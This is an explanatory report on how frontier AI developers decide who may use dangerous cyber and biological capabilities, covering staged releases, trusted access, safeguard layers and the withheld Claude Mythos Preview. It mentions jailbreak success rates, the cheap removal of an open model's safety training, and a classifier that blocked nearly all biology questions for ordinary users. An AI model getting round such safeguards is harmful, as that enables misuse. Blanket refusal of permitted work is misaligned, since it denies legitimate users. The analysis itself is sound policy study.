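# Who May Use Dangerous AI Capabilities: Frontier Developers' Access Policies and How to Judge Their Safety Reasons

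## What does it mean to restrict a dangerous capability?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to decide who may use each one, when, and under what conditions (an access decision). For years, most of them opened each model to any customer who accepted the ordinary terms (general availability) and relied on filters to catch the worst requests. In 2026 their decisions began to diverge, most visibly over models that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them.

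That skill is a dangerous capability, something a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for such models, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Most dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning the same skill can be used to protect or to harm. An engineer who wants to repair a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it must both find it first. In biology, a model that can explain why a laboratory culture keeps dying can help a team make a vaccine, but it can also help someone grow a pathogen. A software company can often repair a flaw soon after learning of it, but nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability to a pathogen in the same way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*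 (2026) similarly cites the difficulty of building defences against some biological and chemical threats, and the prospect of automated defence against cyberattacks. Withholding a cyber capability therefore tends to take more away from defenders than withholding a biological one.

### What a developer can restrict, and by what means

A developer can withhold a model entirely. It can also release the model but block some of its answers, or cap how much output anyone gets. Another option is to keep the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, on its own servers, so that customers can use the model without having a copy of it.

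Caps on quantity matter more than they may seem to. One of OpenAI's tests for a high cyber capability is whether a model removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. A cap could badly hamper someone scanning a hundred thousand programs, even if a security team checking one program would never notice it.

The means differ in whom they stop and in how easily the developer can change its mind.

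| Means | Whom it stops | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (the model learns to decline) | Casual misusers; skilled ones often find a way round | Only by training or issuing another version |
| Classifier (a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them) | Anyone whose text looks dangerous, defenders included | Yes, quickly, and for one customer at a time |
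| Fallback to a weaker model | The same people, though they still get some answer | Yes, quickly |
| Identity checks | Anonymous users and people under a ban; not a thief with a stolen login | Yes |
| Contracts | Organisations with something to lose in court | Yes, within the contract's terms |
| Monitoring | Repeat offenders, after their first attempts | Yes, but answers already given stay given |
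| Removal of training data | Everyone, including defenders, until someone trains the knowledge back in | Slowly, with further training |

No single safeguard is enough by itself. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a September post about a model then close to release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests in testing, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in twelve still got past the model's training, OpenAI added classifiers and account monitoring. Anthropic (2026), in a plan first posted in October 2024, also describes four layers of defence: access controls that fit the safeguards to the user, classifiers that act in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks.

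### One request, five regimes

Access ranges from models used only inside the company to weights that anyone can download. Suppose a bank's security team suspects a flaw in its own payment software. The team asks a model for a short program that triggers the flaw, so that it can prove the flaw is real and later check that the repair works. A thief could use the same program as a first step in robbing the bank.

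**Internal use only.** The bank cannot request a check of its software. It benefits only if the developer's staff happen to examine the software and report what they find. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI was reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra had exploited during testing. A developer's own employees and automated agents still use an internal model, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

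**Named partners.** The developer picks organisations one by one. A large bank on the list gets its test program, probably with few filters, but a small bank with the same problem that isn't on the list gets nothing, however honest it is.

Under **trusted access**, the bank can apply by showing who it is, explaining what it wants the capability for, and accepting the terms. If approved, it receives answers that the developer blocks for users without this access. Anthropic's 2024 plan would vet applicants on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. A dishonest employee at an approved bank would meet both criteria, while an independent researcher might fail because no institution can vouch for them.

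Under **filtered general availability**, anyone can send a request, and the developer knows little about who is asking. The developer can't tell from the request whether the bank owns the software, since a thief can type the same words. The filter will therefore help both if it is lenient or refuse both if it is strict. The bank may well get an explanation of the flaw and a suggested repair, but no test program. OpenAI warned Astra's future customers that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

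**Open weights.** The bank downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, where no outsider sees the request. A bank with an unrepaired flaw may value that privacy highly. If the model refuses, the bank can retrain it until it complies, but a thief can do the same. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing.

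Toh and Jain also list what a developer can still do after release if it hosts the model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. A developer can host a model first and release its weights later, but it cannot undo that release. Even with a hosted model, closing an account does not recover what the user has already saved, such as a working exploit.

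More than one of these regimes can apply to the same model. A developer may offer a model's coding ability to the public but its ability to write exploits only to vetted firms. It is then better to ask who can use each capability than to ask whether the model "is released", which is misleading.

### How a threshold becomes an access decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra protections under a developer's safety policy. Crossing a threshold does not by itself determine who may use the model. OpenAI's framework describes the steps between crossing a threshold and deciding who gets access.

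Before deployment, staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, either decides from that report whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report covers each way the harm could occur, the protection against it, how well that protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

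Who gets access becomes relevant when OpenAI assesses its safeguards. To show that malicious users will not cause severe harm, OpenAI may argue that the model reliably refuses them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people given access are not likely to cause such harm. Trusted access relies on the last argument. The same threshold can therefore lead to quite different releases, depending on which argument the company can support and for which users.

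Astra is a public example of this. OpenAI's top cyber threshold, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described restrictions on the company's own research: stronger isolation, many workloads still on hold, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

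Under the access decision, who could use Astra depended on the capability. General customers would get the model with refusals, classifiers and monitoring. Its advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The 2025 framework gave OpenAI little to check this against. At the Critical level, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not list them. OpenAI described the safeguards Astra needed in the same post where it reported that Astra had them.

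### What the three policies require

OpenAI's wording on deployment is the firmest of the three. It commits not to deploy a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting them by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google allows external deployment of a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For Critical Capability Levels, the higher class of thresholds, Google also requires a structured written argument for safety. It counts limited access as a safeguard, since small private deployments may pose much less risk than public ones. It may skip the capability assessment when deploying to a few trusted testers. The framework does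 not specify who makes up the governance function. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for its thin governance section and its dependence on internal judgment.

Anthropic has moved furthest from its earlier position. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Its reason, given in the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version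 as current on 2 December.

Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users, on models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Its thresholds also cover novel weapons of this kind, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so when it withholds a hacking capability, outsiders can't look up which threshold the model crossed.

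All three companies allow themselves to take a rival's conduct into account. This is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The companies consider marginal risk when they decide on deployment, but it plays little part in their thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help to a would-be weapon-maker with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI.

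- OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to back that up. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework's date.
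- Google treats rivals' models as one ordinary factor among several. If a similar model with weaker protections is already public, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. The clause carries no duty to announce that this reasoning tipped the decision.
- Anthropic normally leaves approval of its periodic Risk Reports to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report as well, and the report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors'.

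Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models. The promise still depends on the evidence about competitors, which Anthropic itself assesses.

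The marginal-risk clauses rest on a sound argument. Withholding a capability that attackers can get from another developer protects few people, and it prevents a bank from using that capability to test its own defenses. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a single careless developer can lower the standard for everybody. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because a company can stay slightly more protective than the worst developer while its own safeguards weaken. One clear advantage of OpenAI's clause for outsiders is that the company must admit to lowering its safeguards when it uses the clause.

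### Sincere, justified, effective

Disputes about access often treat three separate questions as one. A restriction is *sincere* if the developer chose it because of the danger it named, and would have decided otherwise without that danger. It is *justified* if, on the evidence available at the time, the harm it could be expected to prevent outweighed its drawbacks, including those for people like the bank's security team. It is *effective* if less harm occurred than would have occurred without it.

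A restriction can be honest, well-founded or effective without being all three. A company might hold a model back because it is short of computing power, say the reason is safety, and still keep a useful weapon from criminals. Another might honestly fear a model that is no better than free tools, when its own tests could have shown this. Even an honest, well-founded restriction can fail within a week if someone finds a jailbreak or a rival publishes the weights of a similar model.

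Each question also needs its own evidence. An internal memo about a server shortage can help show whether the developer's safety reason was sincere, but it can't show whether attacks fell, and attack statistics can't establish a motive. A developer may also have more than one motive. If safety and a server shortage would each have been enough to keep a model back, neither is the single "real reason", and it is more useful to watch what the developer does once one of them no longer applies.

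## How did developers come to release models in similar ways?

Until 2019, AI researchers mostly published their language models for anyone to download. OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from an opening sentence. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. These harms are much less serious than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's current definition of severe harm.

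OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, along with its training data and training code, and published a model about 8% of that size. The company knew that other groups could rebuild GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right.

In May, OpenAI announced a staged release, meaning a release in steps, to more users or with more capability each time. Each step was a larger version of the model. (OpenAI first counted the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

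| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's reasoning at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found no malicious use, and several groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

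OpenAI gave selected partners early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous one. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that, with some further training, GPT-2 could write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But Synced (2019) reported that when the full model came out in November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

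The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because it is just as consistent with GPT-2 not being worth misusing. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so the company was not the only possible source.

Many researchers thought OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who founded the Keras machine-learning library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. This counts against OpenAI, because reporters could try a model that most scientists could not check. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI policy specialists were more welcoming.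 They were glad that somebody had started on norms for risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020, so withholding GPT-2 protected no sales, though the attention may well have been useful.

Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, raised a more practical objection in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also doubted that releasing the model in stages had helped, since it was so easy to replicate, but saw some value in the precedent.

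### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its next model, at any size. In June 2020 it launched an application programming interface (API) that let customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that selling access would pay for its research. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used a copy anyway. The third, and the only one about misuse, was that an API would let the company respond to harmful uses and adjust access later.

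Vetting dates back at least to the first commercial language models. At first, customers had to apply for access to GPT-3, and OpenAI reviewed each product built on it before launch, asking who would use it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered a tool that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject riskier than one with a narrow purpose. In September 2020, it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

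In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) based a general argument on OpenAI's arrangement. A model is both information, because people can copy and inspect its weights, and a tool, because people can use it. Someone who shares the information can't share only the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they had the full chatbot. The staged release of GPT-2 had a similar defect, since the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news.

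A developer that hosts its model can let people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits, for instance by retraining the model or building their own copy from its answers.

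Shevlane considers the objection that structured access gives developers a great deal of power. He replies in part that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He also argues that publishing a model lets people use it freely without giving them any say over how others use it. This is a fair point about what structured access could become, but in 2022 OpenAI was setting the rules for GPT-3 by itself.

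Hosting also let OpenAI watch how people misused its models, which it could not do with a downloaded GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation and found, among other things, spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of answers to hinder disinformation, but found in a pilot study that such caps had little effect on violations.

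By March 2022, OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for its API because it trusted its ability to detect misuse. Anyone in a supported country could now sign up, and monitoring replaced much of the earlier vetting.

### The pattern after ChatGPT

In November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public for free. Anthropic had delayed an early version of Claude that year, but it and Google launched public chatbots in 2023. From then until early 2026, the three companies released their main models in much the same way. The public could use a hosted model, the model or a filter blocked some answers, and the company published a safety report, often called a system card.

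These reports grew into long documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of the model's safeguards, its effects on users' wellbeing, its honesty, and its behaviour when it acts on its own.

Developers likely converged partly because hosting a model brought in revenue, kept the weights away from competitors, and allowed the company to block misuse. A developer that cared only about money and one that cared only about safety could both have chosen it. The similarity between the companies is therefore weak evidence about why any of them restricted access.

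This similarity also did not extend to the whole industry. Meta was the largest exception. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them about a week later. That July, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, and it kept publishing weights for later versions before it turned to closed models. Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China also became known for publishing weights. Even OpenAI published two downloadable models in August 2025, alongside its hosted ones.

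Leaks blurred the categories further. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Even the three companies did not always publish a safety report by the time of release. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after opening the model to the public in March 2025. Releases had thus roughly converged for the main hosted models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not for frontier AI as a whole.

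### High biological safeguards, public release

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each concluded that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and each released it to the public anyway.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that in internal tests it had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. In a launch-day news report that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Kaplan said Anthropic's modelling suggested that a person might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) made the more cautious claim that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave this kind of help. Anthropic therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it designed for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain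 or make such weapons. It called the decision precautionary.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which paying subscribers could use to browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies combined refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring with tighter security around the weights, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the other safeguards. The deployment measures for Opus 4 deliberately targeted only certain tasks in weapons development and left the rest of biology mostly unrestricted, so someone using Claude to write software or study for an exam would rarely have encountered them. Public release stayed practical because the protections disrupted most customers' work so little.

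Some scientists ran into the standard safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that they can create a lot of friction for legitimate researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

### Did the 2025 models help novices in a laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large experiment that bears on whether these precautions were needed. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants worked alone, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Half of them, chosen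 at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The smaller results slightly favour the AI group. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher share of participants completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

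The participants' experience may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells seems to teach things that text does not. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors a novice may not notice.

This result doesn't prove that the models were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial, although funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

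Still, the trial makes a large effect on untrained people in mid-2025 look unlikely. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken their precautions in case there was such an effect, before anyone had run an experiment of this size. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, particularly when the precaution barely inconveniences most users.

### Who gets help with biology now

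The burden on users rose sharply in 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time, and blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. A weaker model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and that the company did not want to delay the model for everybody else.

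A classifier like this learns from written rules about what to allow and block, and from training examples based on those rules. Anthropic added a safety margin, so the classifier also catches questions that are very probably harmless but are close to dangerous ones. In August, the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85%. Patients could now ask about lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked on Fable 5, so the model was still of little use for professional drug development.

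These subjects are hard to divide into safe and unsafe parts. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also worries that a sophisticated attacker would know how to disguise weapons work as ordinary research.

For this reason, both companies now offer trusted access to vetted scientists, though their terms of use forbid weapons development for everyone.

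- **Anthropic** runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model, with extra safeguards on the public Fable version. Anthropic developed an access programme for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities with the US government. Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is likewise open only to vetted organisations.
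- **OpenAI** has two levels. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. GPT-Rosalind is a separate model for drug discovery and other life sciences research. As OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) explains, applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight, and limit use to approved staff. It began with American companies in April and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools.

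Both of OpenAI's access levels are for organisations, which makes it difficult for a scientist who works alone to get access. Developers also still need to monitor users after vetting them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026 after they evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon.

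*CB Threat Models*, a summary, explains that CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 is its threshold for novel ones, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the rare experts the team would otherwise need. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1, the same rating it had given Opus 5. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

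The second judgment is less certain than it sounds. When Anthropic placed the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The outside assessors at MCNAIR found that the rating of Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and saw it fall short in strategic judgement, original ideas and technical guidance. Such exercises are slow and depend on who takes part, so an outsider can't easily repeat them. The assessors knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

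### Why biology and software invite different rules

The main difference between hacking and biology models is timing. If defenders get a hacking model a few months early, they can repair flaws before attackers can use it, and the restriction can then end. Vaccine makers also benefit from early access, but they must first guess which pathogen to prepare for, then test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. There is no obvious date after which a biology model becomes safe to release to everyone.

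Cybersecurity and biology also differ in who needs the dangerous skills. Software has many defenders, from bank security teams to volunteers who maintain a small piece of free software, and vetting all of them would be hard. The scientists who need help with dangerous pathogens are fewer, and most work in institutions that already have safety officers and controlled laboratories, so a developer can vet them without excluding most defenders.

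Developers' restrictions reflect this. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic let the public search for software flaws but not develop exploits for them, so defenders without special access could still do the first half of their work. In biology, however, it blocked whole subjects.

However, a working exploit can do damage within minutes after a model produces it, while someone with a correct answer about a virus still faces weeks of laboratory work, at which nearly everyone in the Hong trial failed. Many owners also install software repairs late or never. The case for stricter rules in biology therefore depends less on how quickly an answer becomes a weapon than on how much harm a single success could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse.

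## What did Anthropic withhold with Claude Mythos Preview, and how dangerous was it?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Selected organisations would use the model for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not making generally available.

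Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are three large cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview, to scan their own programs and open-source ones.

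Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

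Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", which include no threshold for cyberattacks. The company also judged that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Its only published reason for withholding Mythos Preview was therefore the risk of hacking. A shortage of computing power, the model's price or a fear that others would copy the model could also have favoured a small release.

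### The case for a head start

Anthropic's argument has four steps.

1. The capability is new. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them, which earlier models almost never managed.
2. The capability will spread. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which every other developer is also pursuing.
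3. Defenders need time. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare them to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they are now a standard part of defence. In the short run, however, attackers could gain more if developers release the models carelessly.
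4. The safeguards are not ready. Anthropic could not yet reliably block the model's most dangerous answers while allowing the rest.

The second step limits what the others can justify. If rivals will soon have similar models, withholding this one only gives defenders more time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) estimated the delay at 6 to 12 months and warned that other companies might release such models without protections.

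The third and fourth steps also imply different end dates, because a head start ends when defenders have repaired enough flaws, while a wait for safeguards ends when the safeguards work. Anthropic tied wider release to the safeguards. It planned to try new ones on a forthcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less harm, and then to offer Mythos-class models widely. It did not say how well the safeguards had to perform, or by when.

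On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A week later it launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with filters that would also catch some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The safeguards may well have been good enough by then, but the April announcement had included no standard by which outsiders could judge them.

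### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model. The gap between them was much larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

In one test, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. However, the target was a simplified part of Firefox without the sandbox that keeps malicious web pages from reaching the rest of the computer. The successes also came from repeated attempts on a limited set of flaws, so they don't represent 181 separate ways to break into a computer.

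In a second test, the researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash it could cause, from a simple failure (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 got past tier 2 only once, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Two academic benchmarks followed in May, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version and the repair, and must work out an attack. ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software, and gives the model two hours for each, with some standard defences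 switched off.

| Test | Who ran the Claude models | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | Anthropic | 2 | 181 |
| Complete control of an open-source program | Anthropic | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: attacker can run any code (41 flaws) | Anthropic; the benchmark's authors verified the results | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: attacker can run code, using the intended flaw (898 flaws) | Anthropic | 15 | 157 |

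The gap was much narrower on CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a flaw and only has to make the program crash. *Project Glasswing* also cites this benchmark, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the scores as 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. A later correction raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%.

To find unknown flaws, the researchers gave Mythos Preview a project's code in a sealed-off environment, with a short instruction to look for a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files that Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then discarded trivial reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The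 run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Some of the other prominent examples were less alarming than they sounded. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit. They also report a more worrying case, in which Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

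In April, outsiders could hardly check Anthropic's boldest claim, that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. Anthropic had hired security contractors to review 198 of the reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them and were within one level for 98%. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs it had already ranked as most severe, so the model's ratings may be less accurate for the rest.

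Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports. Once it publishes a report, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Until then, the fingerprint proves nothing about the file's contents.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

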